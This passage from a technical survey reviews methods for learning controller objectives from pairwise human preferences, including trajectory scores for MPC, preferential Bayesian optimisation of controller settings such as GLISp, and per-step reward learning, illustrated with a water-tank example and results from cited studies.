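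A score is also easier to learn than a classifier that predicts which of two trajectories is preferred, because it has half as many inputs. If two numbers describe a trajectory, the score has two inputs and the classifier has four. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) point out this drawback of earlier methods in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*.

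### Why the score belongs to the whole trajectory

In the tank example, the expert's answer gives information only about the difference between the two totals, 1.64 and 1.83. Assigning all of the 1.64 to the last step, or splitting it among the three steps in some other way, would not change the predicted probability or the loss. The controller doesn't need the split either, because MPC compares complete plans by their totals. The best argument for learning only a score for the whole trajectory is that a value for each step would be an additional assumption that neither the data nor the controller requires.

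Without that assumption, the score can take forms that no sum over steps can express. Suppose the expert cares about the largest input in a run, which is 0.5 for the slow controller and 0.9 for the fast one. With q = 2 and r = 1, the slow run scores 2.95 and the fast run scores 2.84, so the fast run is better because its score is lower. Adding c times the largest input reverses the order once c exceeds 0.29. The new term depends on all the inputs together, since raising one has no effect while another is larger. MPC can still minimise the new score with little extra effort.

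Krupa and colleagues did not use this freedom. In both of their experiments, σ was the classical quadratic cost, which is a sum of one term per step. The negative of each term can serve as a per-step reward, so the approach of Christiano and colleagues could have learned the same function from the same labels. In their later paper, El Hasnaouy and colleagues add a term for the last predicted state, but the score is still a sum. They also fitted a quadratic for their second preference rule, which was based on settling time, although a richer score was an obvious option there. The experiments support learning from comparisons of whole runs, but they provide no evidence that a score that can't be divided into steps works better, or even that it works.

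### Keeping the score easy to minimise

The quadratic form is practical for MPC, which must find the best plan again at every step, often within a fraction of a second. If the dynamics are linear and the score is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never lies below the graph, every local minimum is also a global minimum, and solvers find it reliably.

A quadratic cost is convex only if no combination of states or inputs can make it negative, and weights that fit the labels may not meet this condition. In the tank example, q = 1 and r = −1 rank the fast run first, as the expert did. But an MPC controller with these weights would have no best plan. The last input affects none of the levels in the cost, so increasing it would lower the cost without limit through the −u² term. If the pump's power were limited, the plan would end with the pump at full power.

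Krupa and colleagues rule this out through the way they write the matrices. They don't learn Q itself but its Cholesky factor L, a matrix with zeros above the diagonal for which Q = LL′. For two states, let the rows of L be (2, 0) and (1, 3). Then Q has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 10), and

x′Qx = (2x₁ + x₂)² + (3x₂)²

A sum of squares can't be negative, whatever numbers L contains. If the diagonal entries of L are positive, the sum is zero only when x is zero. The program therefore keeps those entries at 0.01 or more and treats R the same way. It also keeps the first diagonal entry of Q at 1 or more, which limits rescaling of the whole cost and avoids very small numbers. For the three objects on springs, θ has 24 entries, 21 for Q and 3 for R.

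The encoding creates no false minima. The score is linear in the entries of Q and R, so fitting those entries is an ordinary logistic regression on 24 sums per trajectory, with a convex loss. Each allowed Q has exactly one factor L with a positive diagonal, and the squared entries of L add up to the sum of Q's diagonal, so the penalty is also linear in Q. Fits from different starting points can therefore differ only if several solutions are equally good or the solver stopped early.

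An input-convex neural network, which restricts some of its weights to non-negative values, can represent a much wider range of convex functions than a quadratic can. Krupa and colleagues also allow ordinary neural networks, though the search for a plan may then end in a poor local minimum. Separately, they warn that MPC does not guarantee stability in this general setting.

The score need not use every recorded signal. It can depend on the states and inputs, on the measured outputs and inputs, or on the starting state and inputs alone. The last choice loses no information if the dynamics are known and free of disturbances, since the starting state and inputs then determine everything else. The choice of signals also affects the controller. If the tank's score ignored the inputs, MPC would remove the whole deviation in one step, no matter how much the expert wanted to limit effort. The score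 can also take the target as an argument, so that one fit serves several targets.

### The test with a hidden quadratic cost

Krupa and colleagues tested whether comparisons can recover a cost by generating the preferences from a hidden cost instead of asking an expert. The hidden cost covers ten steps of the three-mass system, with a weight of 40 on each position, 5 on each velocity and 0.2 on each force. The preferred run is always the one with the lower hidden cost.

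The 50 recorded runs started from positions between −0.3 and 0.3 and velocities between −0.05 and 0.05. Their LQR controllers had random weights with diagonal entries between 0.1 and 10, so none could weight position more than 100 times as heavily as force. The hidden cost weights position 200 times as heavily as force, so a successful fit has to extrapolate beyond the weights of the controllers that produced the data.

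The researchers fitted the quadratic score to between 20 and 1,000 pairs. Each time, they started the fit from 20 random values of θ and kept the result that was most accurate on 500 further test pairs. They then ran MPC with the fitted score from 200 new random starting states for 30 steps each, and measured the hidden cost of the runs. In the table, 1 is the average cost under MPC with the hidden objective.

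| Objective of the controller | Test accuracy | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cost | – | 1.000 | 4.426 |
| Random weights | 82.6% | 1.833 | 10.532 |
| Fitted to 20 pairs | 92.0% | 1.355 | 5.491 |
| Fitted to 60 pairs | 94.8% | 1.108 | 4.598 |
| Fitted to 100 pairs | 95.0% | 1.230 | 5.192 |
| Fitted to 400 pairs | 99.4% | 1.043 | 4.536 |
| Fitted to 1,000 pairs | 99.8% | 1.013 | 4.404 |

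With 1,000 pairs, the learned controller performs only 1.3% worse on the hidden objective, on average, than a controller given that objective. Its worst run is slightly better than the other's. This is possible because the controllers plan ten steps ahead but the runs last thirty, so the hidden weights are not exactly the best ones to plan with.

The learned Q and R typically had large off-diagonal entries, even though the hidden matrices are diagonal. Quite different weights can evidently produce much the same control, so it is risky to infer an expert's priorities from a fitted Q.

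The figures overstate how well the method works with small datasets. Choosing the best of 20 fits by test accuracy requires labels for the 500 test pairs, which a real expert would also have had to supply. The result for 20 pairs therefore uses up to 520 comparisons. El Hasnaouy and colleagues later wrote that learned scores needed hundreds of comparisons before they outperformed the controllers that produced the data.

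The accuracies for large datasets may also be unreliable. Krupa and colleagues describe drawing their pairs from the 50 recorded runs, which form only 1,225 different pairs. If they drew the test pairs from the same runs, many of the 500 test pairs must also have been among the 1,000 training pairs. The cost figures don't have this problem because they come from new runs with new starting states.

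Another limitation is that the hidden cost and the fitted score were both quadratic and the labels contained no errors, so some θ was certain to reproduce every label. The success therefore shows only that the fitting works under ideal conditions. The comparison with random weights also sets a low bar, since an engineer who tuned the weights by hand would surely do better than 1.833.

### Why accuracy does not rank the controllers

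The fits to 60 and 100 pairs are almost equally accurate, at 94.8% and 95.0%, a difference of one pair out of 500. But the controller from the 60-pair fit has a cost 10.8% above the ideal, while the cost of the controller from the 100-pair fit is 23.0% above it. Krupa and colleagues report one selected fit for each size, so luck may have decided which controller did better, but it doesn't explain how scores with almost the same accuracy can produce such different controllers.

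This can happen with the tank. One set of weights has q/r = 1 and another has q/r = 200, the ratio of position to force in the hidden cost. If the slow run and the fast run start from the same level, the slow run always scores better under the first set and the fast run always scores better under the second.

Now suppose the slow run starts from a and the fast run from b. Every cost grows with the square of the starting level, so the slow run has the lower cost under the first set of weights when b²/a² exceeds 0.90, and under the second when it exceeds 1.30. The two sets therefore rank the runs differently only when the size of b is between 95% and 114% of the size of a. If both starting levels are random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3, the rankings match in about 91% of pairs. But they differ whenever both runs start from the same level, and only those pairs bear on the controller's choice.

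Unequal starting states probably also explain why random weights reached 82.6% accuracy in the experiment, so a test accuracy of 95% should be compared with 82.6%, not with the 50% expected by chance. Pairs with similar starting states are more informative, but they still compare runs from random controllers, some of them poor. A score can rank bad runs correctly and still be inaccurate on the good plans that MPC has to choose among from a single state.

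The same problem affects the selection of the fits. Keeping the most accurate of 20 fits may have meant discarding one that gave a better controller. El Hasnaouy and colleagues instead fit twice in each round and keep the parameters whose controller has the shorter worst settling time in ten simulated runs. They note that with a real expert, this would require asking which of the two controllers is preferable. This extra question addresses the behaviour the engineer cares about.

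### Scores built from trajectory features

Roboticists were fitting whole-trajectory scores to comparisons years before Krupa and colleagues applied the idea to MPC. In an early example, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) tested their method in simulated driving and then with real people. These scores are usually weighted sums of features, which are numbers that summarise a whole run, and better runs get higher scores.

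Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, set it out as

R(T) = w₁φ₁(T) + … + w_dφ_d(T)

where φ₁ to φ_d are features that the designer chooses and w₁ to w_d are the weights to learn. The quadratic cost has the same form with the sign reversed. In the tank, the features are the sum of squared levels and the sum of squared inputs, and the weights are −q and −r. A comparison depends only on the differences between the features of the two runs, 0.3024 and −0.4901 in the example. An answer without error rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through zero, just as the expert's choice of the fast run ruled out ratios below 1.62.

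These researchers keep a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best fit. After each answer, they multiply the probability of every candidate w by the probability that the logistic model gives that answer under that w, then rescale so that the total is 1. Suppose q/r = 1 and q/r = 2, both with r = 1, are equally likely at first. The expert's preference for the fast run has a probability of 0.453 under the first and 0.529 under the second, so the second rises from 50% to 54%. One answer about two runs with similar scores changes the distribution little. The distribution also records how uncertain each weight remains, which a single θ* does not. They handle the free scale of the score by limiting the length of w to 1, whereas Krupa and colleagues use a penalty and a lower bound.

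Features can describe a whole run, such as a car's average speed or its smallest distance from another car. A sum over steps can't give that smallest distance. But the designer has to think of the features, and if an expert cares about something that no feature measures, no choice of weights can represent it.

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, therefore let a small neural network learn one more feature from the comparisons. They began with four features of a simulated car: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding a collision. Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of trajectories, 70 for training and 30 for choosing among networks. Each driver then compared a standard set of 75 test pairs. The learned feature raised test accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver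 whose answers the four original features already predicted best.

These were real answers, and the researchers selected their networks without looking at the test pairs, so the improvement is more credible than an accuracy chosen on the test set. However, every feature in this study, including the learned one, was a sum over steps. The four hand-written features left out something that most of the drivers cared about, and adding another per-step term captured part of it.

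### Gaussian-process scores

A second weakness of a weighted sum, even with the right features, is that it always rises or always falls as a feature increases, so it can't score a moderate value highest. Bıyık and colleagues replace the sum with a free-form function of the features, R(T) = f(φ(T)), and model f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which runs with similar features are likely to have similar scores. The similarity of two runs decreases with the squared distance between their features. Since comparisons depend only on differences between scores, the method can set f to zero at one arbitrary point without changing any prediction.

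Their user study shows the weakness. Ten people each privately assigned scores from 2 to 9 to the eight targets in a version of mini-golf, then taught a robot arm to play it. The two features were the speed and angle of the shot, the only things the robot could vary. A weighted sum of speed and angle is highest at a corner of the possible range, so a shot towards a target in the middle can never have the highest sum.

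After 15 comparisons for each method, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of a person's answers to new questions and the weighted sum 62%. Each method then played the shot it scored highest, and the participants rated the shots from 1 to 9 without knowing which method had produced each one. The Gaussian process's shots averaged 6.9 and the weighted sum's 3.4. The accuracies come from only five test questions per person, but the ratings directly measure how people judged the behaviour each score produced. In the three-mass experiment, too, a modest difference in accuracy could go with a large difference in behaviour.

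The task suited the flexible method because a weighted sum could not reach some of the targets. In simulations where the true score was itself a weighted sum, the simpler model learned faster. On a simulated swimming robot with ten features, the Gaussian process had still not caught up after 200 comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues note that the method becomes slow with many features or many comparisons, and that using the raw trajectory in place of features is usually unrealistic. A further difficulty for MPC is that a Gaussian-process score is generally not convex, so minimizing it over all plans at every time step is much harder than choosing one golf shot.

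### A quadratic score that changes with the situation

A plain quadratic cost can't favour fast control far from the target and gentle control close to it. Masti, Basciani and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins*, get round this limitation and keep the cost quadratic. Their subject is the digital twin, a software model of a real system that also chooses actions for it. The learned cost of an action u in a situation x₀ is

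f(u, x₀) = ½ u′H(x₀)u + q(x₀)′u

A neural network takes the starting state x₀ and returns the linear term q(x₀) and a matrix S(x₀), which gives H = SS′. As with the Cholesky factor, this product makes the cost convex in u. For each x₀, the solver's problem is an ordinary quadratic one, but the weights can vary with x₀. The cost has the form of a score of the starting state and inputs.

For fitting, they replace the logistic model with a ranking loss. If the expert prefers action A to action B, the pair contributes

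max(0, f(A, x₀) − f(B, x₀) + δ)

where δ is a positive margin. Once A scores lower than B by at least δ, the pair contributes nothing. With δ = 1 and a gap of 1.5 in favour of A, the ranking loss is zero, while the logistic loss is still 0.20 and would fall further if the gap widened. During training, two identical copies of the network evaluate the two actions, and the loss compares their results. Krupa and colleagues' difference of two scores works in the same way.

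Masti and colleagues considered input-convex neural networks but rejected them because some decisions in their control problem are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to open a temporary hospital. Solvers for such problems handle quadratic costs well, but few are reliable with general non-linear costs.

Their test case assigns Covid patients from nine counties to 23 hospitals, which is a single decision rather than a trajectory. A formula again made the comparisons in place of people, adding the original cost of an assignment to an artificial measure of how acceptable it was. With 448 error-free comparisons, the learned cost led to a better assignment than the original cost in an average of 48.4 of 52 situations over seven repetitions. With 1,344 comparisons, it did so in all 52.

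The original cost does not account for acceptability, so it is an easy baseline to beat. When 30% of the labels were wrong, the average fell to 18.7 situations with 448 comparisons but only to 47.1 with 1,344 comparisons. With 20% wrong, the averages were 44.9 and 41.4 respectively, so more data did not always help. The flipped labels were chosen at random, so these figures don't apply to an expert who repeats the same mistake.

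## Learning a score for the controller's settings

A trajectory score is computed from a description of the run, either its states and inputs or a list of features, so it can't represent anything the description leaves out. For example, a person walking in a powered exoskeleton can feel that one gait is more comfortable than another, even though no sensor measures comfort. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the controller's settings instead of the trajectory. The expert still watches two runs and picks the better one, but the algorithm records only the two lists of settings and the expert's choice.

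### From runs to settings

If the starting state and the task are fixed and there are no disturbances, the settings ξ determine the run, T(ξ). An expert who judges runs by a score σ therefore also has a score for settings:

G(ξ) = σ(T(ξ))

The algorithm approximates G directly and does not need σ or the system's dynamics. It can tune anything an engineer can change between runs, including horizons and solver tolerances. It can also account for things outside the trajectory. In Zhu and colleagues' driving example, the most important requirement is that the controller finishes each calculation before the next input is due. Computing time depends on the settings but is not one of the car's states or inputs.

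*GLISp-R* (Previtali, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2022) uses Debreu's theorem to justify assuming that G is continuous. The theorem requires continuous preferences, which is a stronger assumption for settings than for runs. A small increase in a gain can make a stable closed loop unstable, so two nearly identical settings can produce very different runs. G may also have several local minima even if σ is convex, which makes its lowest point hard to find.

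### How GLISp chooses the next run

Zhu and colleagues use GLISp, an algorithm that Bemporad and Piga developed for optimising from preferences. It starts with a few random settings, then repeats four steps:

1. Fit a surrogate Ĝ, an approximation of G, to all the answers so far.
2. Use Ĝ to choose new settings.
3. Run the system with them.
4. Ask the expert to compare the new run with the best one so far.

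The surrogate is a weighted sum of radial basis functions, which are bumps centred on the settings already tested:

Ĝ(ξ) = β₁φ(ξ, ξ₁) + … + β_Nφ(ξ, ξ_N)

A common choice of bump is φ = 1/(1 + ε²d⁴), where d is the distance between the two settings and ε controls the width. Each answer sets a margin condition on the weights β, and the program minimises the total slack plus a small multiple of the squared weights. Because the objective is quadratic and the conditions are linear, a quadratic programming solver finds the best weights reliably.

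In the water tank example, the rule is u = −kx and k is the only setting. Suppose the expert prefers k = 0.9 to k = 0.5, and then k = 0.7 to k = 0.9. With ε = 10, a margin of 1 and no slack, the smallest weights that fit both answers are −2.14 for the bump at 0.5, −1.76 for the bump at 0.7 and −3.53 for the bump at 0.9. The surrogate is −4.65 at 0.5, −5.65 at 0.9 and −6.65 at 0.7. Its lowest point is near 0.73, a setting that nobody has tried.

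Always testing the lowest point of Ĝ could leave the search in the wrong valley. GLISp therefore minimises an acquisition function, a rule for choosing the next test that also rewards distance from earlier ones:

a(ξ) = Ĝ(ξ)/ΔĜ − δz(ξ)

Here ΔĜ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of Ĝ at the tested settings. The function z is zero at the tested settings and grows with distance from them, up to a limit. The search relies entirely on the surrogate when δ is zero and ignores the expert's answers when δ is very large.

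Even with this term, GLISp can get stuck in a local optimum, and Previtali and colleagues point out that it had no proof of convergence. Their version, GLISp-r, varies the balance between the two terms and has one. But the proof relies on the tests eventually coming arbitrarily close to every allowed setting, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the result after 50 runs.

### The reactor and the overtaking car

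Zhu and colleagues tested GLISp on two simulated systems. For each, they allowed 50 runs, which gave 49 comparisons. The first ten runs used random settings. The first author made all the comparisons.

The first system was a chemical reactor, in which the controller had to lower the concentration of a reactant from 8.56 to 2 kgmol/m³ by changing the coolant temperature. The expert wanted the change to finish within two days and end within 3% of the target, without wasting energy on cooling. GLISp tuned the time between control steps, the prediction horizon and the weight on changes in the input. The final settings were 0.31 hours between steps, a horizon of 26 steps and a log weight of −1.79.

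For comparison, the researchers wrote a formula that added up the duration, the changes in coolant temperature and the final error. They then gave a similar optimiser, which uses numerical scores, 50 runs to minimise it. It chose a step of 0.25 hours, the same horizon and a log weight of −0.91, and the resulting control was similar. Writing the formula had taken several rounds of trial and error, which are not counted in the 50 runs. Because the researchers had adjusted the formula to match the expert's preferences, the agreement shows that GLISp can save the work of writing a formula, but not that it finds better settings.

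In the second test, a car travelling at 50 km/h had to overtake one travelling at 40 km/h. GLISp tuned five settings and set the control step to 0.085 seconds, the shortest allowed. The longest calculation took 0.0808 seconds, about 5% less than the control step, so the controller narrowly met the expert's most important requirement. The researchers considered the driving satisfactory. They had tried to write a formula for this task too, but failed, so they had nothing to compare the result with.

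The expert knew the purpose of the study, and the screen showed the settings next to the plots, so seeing the settings could have influenced the answers. Both tests show that about 50 runs can be enough for a skilled person to reach a result they accept, but no one else judged the final controllers.

### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

GLISp fits one surrogate and uses distance as a rough substitute for uncertainty, whereas preferential Bayesian optimisation calculates the uncertainty. It models the score of the settings as a Gaussian process, as Bıyık and colleagues did for features of a run. It usually models the expert's errors with Gaussian noise, like Wilson and colleagues' model. Each answer changes the probability of every possible score function. The resulting distribution is not Gaussian, so programs approximate it with a Gaussian or draw random samples from it.

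A common way to choose the next pair is to maximise the expected value of the better of the two settings, where higher values are better. Suppose the best setting so far has a known value of 1. One candidate has an expected value of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has an expected value of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The expected value of the better setting is 1.01 if the known setting is paired with the first candidate and 1.20 if it is paired with the second. The program therefore tests the second candidate, which is probably worse than the known setting but could be much better.

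It is unclear whether this works better than GLISp. In *C-GLISp*, GLISp found better solutions than an early preferential Bayesian method on all three mathematical test problems, but Stenger and colleagues know of no comparison between GLISp and the more recent Bayesian methods.

### Gaits for an exoskeleton

The most convincing test with real users is an early one, reported in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019). Three able-bodied people walked in Atalante, a motorised leg exoskeleton. The researchers had computed a stable gait in advance for each of 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. Their algorithm, CoSpar, also uses a Gaussian process. Before each trial, it draws a random score function that is plausible given the answers so far and selects the gait that function scores highest.

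Each person completed 20 trials and compared each gait with the one before, because people found it hard to remember more than two gaits. They could also ask for a longer or shorter step. CoSpar treated each request as a preference for the suggested gait over the one just tried, so one trial could provide two preferences.

Afterwards, each person walked with the gaits that had the highest, average and lowest estimated scores, in random order and without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. All three people's rankings matched the learned scores, which would happen by chance only once in 216 times. Because the test was blind, the result is more credible than a judgement by someone who knows the settings. But the gaits were far apart in score, so the test doesn't show that the top gait was better than its close neighbours.

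The walkers preferred different step lengths, so one person's score could not simply have replaced another's. The researchers also measured the walkers' energy use, but it did not help predict preferences because the exoskeleton did the work of walking.

### Runs that crash

Trying unfamiliar settings will sometimes make a machine fall over or become unstable. Zhu and colleagues stop such a run but still let the expert compare it with another. If both runs are unstable, the expert can prefer the one that lasted longer. But this method counts losing a comparison because of a crash the same as losing one narrowly.

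*C-GLISp* also collects labels for whether each run was feasible and whether it was satisfactory, and uses them to steer the search away from settings that are likely to fail. On the hardest of the three test problems, 96 of 100 C-GLISp searches ended at a feasible solution, compared with 66 for GLISp. However, GLISp's feasible solutions were typically better, with a median value of −0.52 against −0.36 for C-GLISp. The best possible value was −0.58.

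Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) use a simpler method in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*. When a user reports a crash, their program adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed setting loses to every setting that has not crashed. After 12 successful runs and 3 crashes, this gives 36 extra comparisons without asking the user more questions.

They tested it on mathematical functions where about half of all settings counted as crashes. When each new run was compared with the best so far, the crash reports cut the share of runs that crashed from 30% to 11% and slightly improved the final settings. When two new runs were compared with each other, the share fell only from 18% to 12%. The often-quoted 63% reduction therefore depends on how the program chooses its pairs.

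In a test on a real pendulum, 4 of 20 swing-ups failed when the method used crash reports, and 8 of 20 failed when it didn't. With a small weight attached to the pendulum, the figures were 6 and 8. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. In another test, three lab members each spent 15 trials tuning the backflip of a small quadcopter. One ended with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. A crashed trial took a median of 75 seconds and a successful one 25, so avoiding crashes saves time as well as reducing wear.

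### An expert who disagrees with their own formula

*How to Capture Human Preference* (De Witte, Taets and colleagues, 2025) compared an expert's choices with a formula the expert had helped design. A robot arm had to push a block to a target, and the researchers tuned four settings that determined how quickly the controller corrected different errors. Each search used 30 runs in 15 pairs, the first two of them random. Three algorithms each made three searches, so the expert made 135 comparisons.

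The formula was a weighted sum of the time taken, the final distance from the target and the sideways movement of the robot's finger. The first weights did not match the expert's choices, which favoured accuracy and smoothness over speed. The researchers therefore adjusted the weights until the runs that the expert rated highest also had the lowest costs. Even then, the expert sometimes chose the run with the higher cost. Most of these disagreements involved runs that were not among the best, and the researchers found no clear pattern they could use to correct the formula.

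They then fitted a Gaussian process to all of the expert's comparisons and used it as a fixed cost function. An ordinary optimiser searched for settings that minimised it, without further comparisons from the expert. The new settings did better on this learned cost than those from the original searches. That comparison is partly circular, because the optimiser had minimised the same function. But the researchers also ran the settings on the robot and found that the expert's opinion agreed with the learned cost. One slow push with a large correction at the end had a low cost under the written formula but a high learned cost.

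A formula might still fit the expert's preferences despite these disagreements, since the expert's formula had only three terms and some of the choices may have been mistakes. But an engineer using the same formula would have tuned the robot to an objective that the expert did not fully share. The search may also have missed better settings outside the allowed range. In one illustrated run, the best settings took about 6 seconds instead of 20, but two of the four were at the edge of that range.

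### Adding measurements and simulations

The methods so far ignore what sensors record during a run, although some of it is probably related to what the expert likes. Cercola, Lomuscio and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization*, add a term to GLISp's fitting problem:

λ Σ ( Ĝ(ξ_i) − w₁J₁(ξ_i) − … − w_pJ_p(ξ_i) )²

Here J₁ to J_p are measurements of each run, such as the vertical acceleration of a car. The program learns their weights w together with the surrogate, and chooses λ by testing how well the fit predicts answers left out of the fitting. If the measurements don't help, λ can fall to zero, which gives ordinary GLISp.

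In a simulation of a car going over a bump, the new method tuned two dampers almost perfectly in about seven iterations. Its final error was about a tenth of GLISp's. But the comparisons came from a formula that was a weighted sum of the same two measurements the method used, so the researchers had given the program the correct form of the answer. A second, fairer test tuned four settings and added a penalty for loss of tyre grip, which the measurements did not include. The new method again had a lower average error than GLISp.

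Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, begin with 100 simulated runs and a rough numerical model of what drivers like. They then use comparisons to correct this model. In their more successful version, the final score is the rough score plus a correction, each modeled by its own Gaussian process.

They tuned five weights in the planner of a self-driving car for a simulated passenger. Without the numerical data, preferential Bayesian optimisation needed 10 to 15 comparisons, or 20 to 30 runs, to find settings as good as those found in simulation before the first question. With the data, a passenger would also have sat through fewer unpleasant drives. This advantage depends on how well the rough model matches the passenger. Here, the rough model came from the recorded driving of many people, and the simulated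 passenger preferred whatever was closest to the recorded driving of one person. Basu and colleagues' participants often preferred a style other than their own, so the model might need more correction for real passengers.

### Small steps instead of a surrogate

A program can also improve settings without modelling the score. The method in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) changes the current settings by a small amount δ in a random direction, then compares a run using the changed settings with one using the current settings. If the changed settings give the preferred run, the method moves the settings in that direction. Otherwise, it moves them the opposite way. In the tank, the method might compare k = 0.50 with k = 0.55 and increase k if the expert prefers the second run.

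Every move has the same length, however large the difference between the runs. The researchers prove that the average slope of the score at the settings visited falls as the number of steps grows, but only down to a floor that depends on the noise. Their bound also contains a term proportional to δ, which they omit from their summary of the result. Reducing δ lowers this term but makes the two runs harder to tell apart, which raises the part of the bound due to noise.

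They tested the method on an LQR problem with one state and one input, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.1u(t) plus random noise, and used a formula to make the comparisons. When the starting gain was at most 1 above the best one, the method moved it towards the correct value at both noise levels they tried. A method of this kind can only improve settings that are already reasonable, and each step needs two runs. It is therefore better suited to a simulation than to an expert with limited time.

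### What a new task would require

Suppose the tank's expert is satisfied with k = 0.73, and an engineer then installs a pump that moves twice as much water for the same input. The old rule, u = −0.73x, now removes 146% of the deviation at each step, so a level of 1 becomes −0.46. The surrogate describes only how the expert liked each k with the old pump, so the engineer has to run the system and ask the expert again.

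A trajectory score would still apply to the new pump. With q/r = 2 and a three-step horizon, MPC also removes 73% of the deviation with the old pump. Given a model of the new pump, it removes 90% without overshooting, and nobody has to make another comparison. MPC can handle new limits or a new starting state in the same way. This assumes that the expert's preferences between runs have not changed and that the score is accurate for the new runs.

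The contrast is weaker if the tuned settings are the weights of an MPC cost, as in Zhu and colleagues' examples, because that cost also adapts to a new model or limit. But the expert chose the weights based on the runs they produced with a particular horizon and control step, so the weights may compensate for faults that a different controller doesn't have. One can also make the surrogate depend on conditions such as the temperature, as Stenger and colleagues describe for numerical scores, but the search then has to cover those conditions as well as the settings.

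The cost of a comparison differs too. Once Krupa and colleagues had recorded 50 runs, they could label more pairs without running the system again. A search over settings needs at least one new run for nearly every question:

| Study | Settings | Runs | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, reactor | 3 | 50 | 49 |
| Zhu and colleagues, car | 5 | 50 | 49 |
| Tucker and colleagues, step length | 1 | 20 per person | up to 19 per person |
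| De Witte and colleagues, robot arm | 4 | 30 per search | 15 per search |
| Menn and colleagues, balancing robot | 4 | 20 per task | 15 per task |

Comparing each new run with the best so far takes one run per question, provided that the expert remembers the best run or has a recording. On the balancing robot, a small unicycle that the user steered by hand, the best run was hard to remember, so the user could repeat it. Comparing two new runs takes two runs per question. De Witte and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should report the number of runs as well as the number of comparisons.

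By that measure, Zhu and colleagues and Krupa and colleagues used the same amount of data, 50 runs each. Zhu and colleagues needed only 49 answers, but their settings were for one task. Krupa and colleagues used up to 1,000 training labels to learn a cost that worked from 200 new starting states. A search over settings is therefore attractive when the expert's time is scarce, the task is fixed and there are only a few settings to tune. The studies in the table tuned at most five. The quadratic cost for the three objects on springs has 24 parameters, and 50 tests would sample such a large space very sparsely.

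## Learning a reward for each step

Many controllers are neural networks with far too many parameters to tune by searching over settings. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) trains a network with about 20,000 parameters to fly a drone through loops. Reinforcement learning can adjust that many parameters because it uses a signal from every step of every run. Reinforcement learning researchers therefore usually assume that an expert judges a run by a sum of per-step rewards, and they look for a reward that explains the expert's choices.

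### The partial-return model

The standard formula is the one that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Let r(x, u) be the reward for applying input u in state x. The partial return R(T) of a clip T is the sum of the rewards in it, and the model is

P(expert prefers T₁ to T₂) = exp(R(T₁)) / ( exp(R(T₁)) + exp(R(T₂)) )

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R(T₁)) gives 1/(1 + exp(R(T₂) − R(T₁))). This is the logistic formula for trajectory scores with σ(T) = −R(T), and the cross-entropy loss is also the same. The only difference is that a partial return has to be a sum in which the same function r scores every step, while a trajectory score can be any function of the run.

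In the water tank, with both weights at 1, the slow run has rewards of −1.25, −0.31 and −0.08, which add up to −1.64. The fast run has −1.81, −0.02 and almost 0, which add up to −1.83. In a sum like this, a jolt counts the same at the start of a clip as at the end.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. A gap of 6 then gives a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.998, and the chance of a wrong answer never falls below 5%, however large the gap. This makes the fit less sensitive to careless clicks on easy pairs.

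### What a step-level signal makes possible

A sum allows dynamic programming, which solves a long problem one step at a time. Let V(x) be the highest total reward still obtainable from state x. Then

V(x) = max over u of [ r(x, u) + V(f(x, u)) ]

where the V on the right has one step fewer to go. In the tank, the best last input is zero, so V = −x² with one step left. With two steps left, the best input is −0.5x and V = −1.5x². With three, it is −0.6x and V = −1.6x². This is the controller from the first section that removes 60% of the level, and each further step needs only one more small calculation. The same per-step reward therefore works for any horizon.

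Dynamic programming can also work with totals other than sums. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) derives similar equations for other totals that can be built up one step at a time, such as a discounted maximum. Random dynamics make this harder. Suppose the present input has size 0.5, and the largest later input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The largest input overall then averages 0.75, but taking the maximum of 0.5 and the average later value gives only 0.5. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that replacing the future total with its average works only if the overall total is a constant plus a multiple of the future total, which is true of a sum but not of a maximum.

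Per-step rewards also help when the dynamics are unknown and the program has to learn by trial and error. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the reward at each step varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The total reward then has a standard deviation of 10, which makes an improvement of 1 at a single step hard to detect. With a reward for each step, the program can at least exclude the rewards that came before the input it is evaluating.

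Christiano and colleagues' results support this approach. With 700 human comparisons for each task, their method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 1,400 comparisons generated by a formula, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success. They had no formula for backflips, but they taught a one-legged robot to do them with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

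### Dividing one label among many steps

An expert who prefers one clip to another doesn't say which steps made it better. The problem of dividing the credit or blame among the steps is known as credit assignment. Suppose the expert prefers the fast run in the tank. Here are two rewards that explain the choice:

| Reward | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 whenever the level is within 0.2 of the target | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
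| 2 whenever the input is larger than 0.8 | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Both rewards give totals of 2 and 0, so the predicted probability and the loss are the same. But a controller that maximises the first reward brings the level to the target and keeps it there, while one that maximises the second pumps water in and out forever. Distinguishing the two rewards requires comparisons between other runs, such as one with large inputs that ends far from the target.

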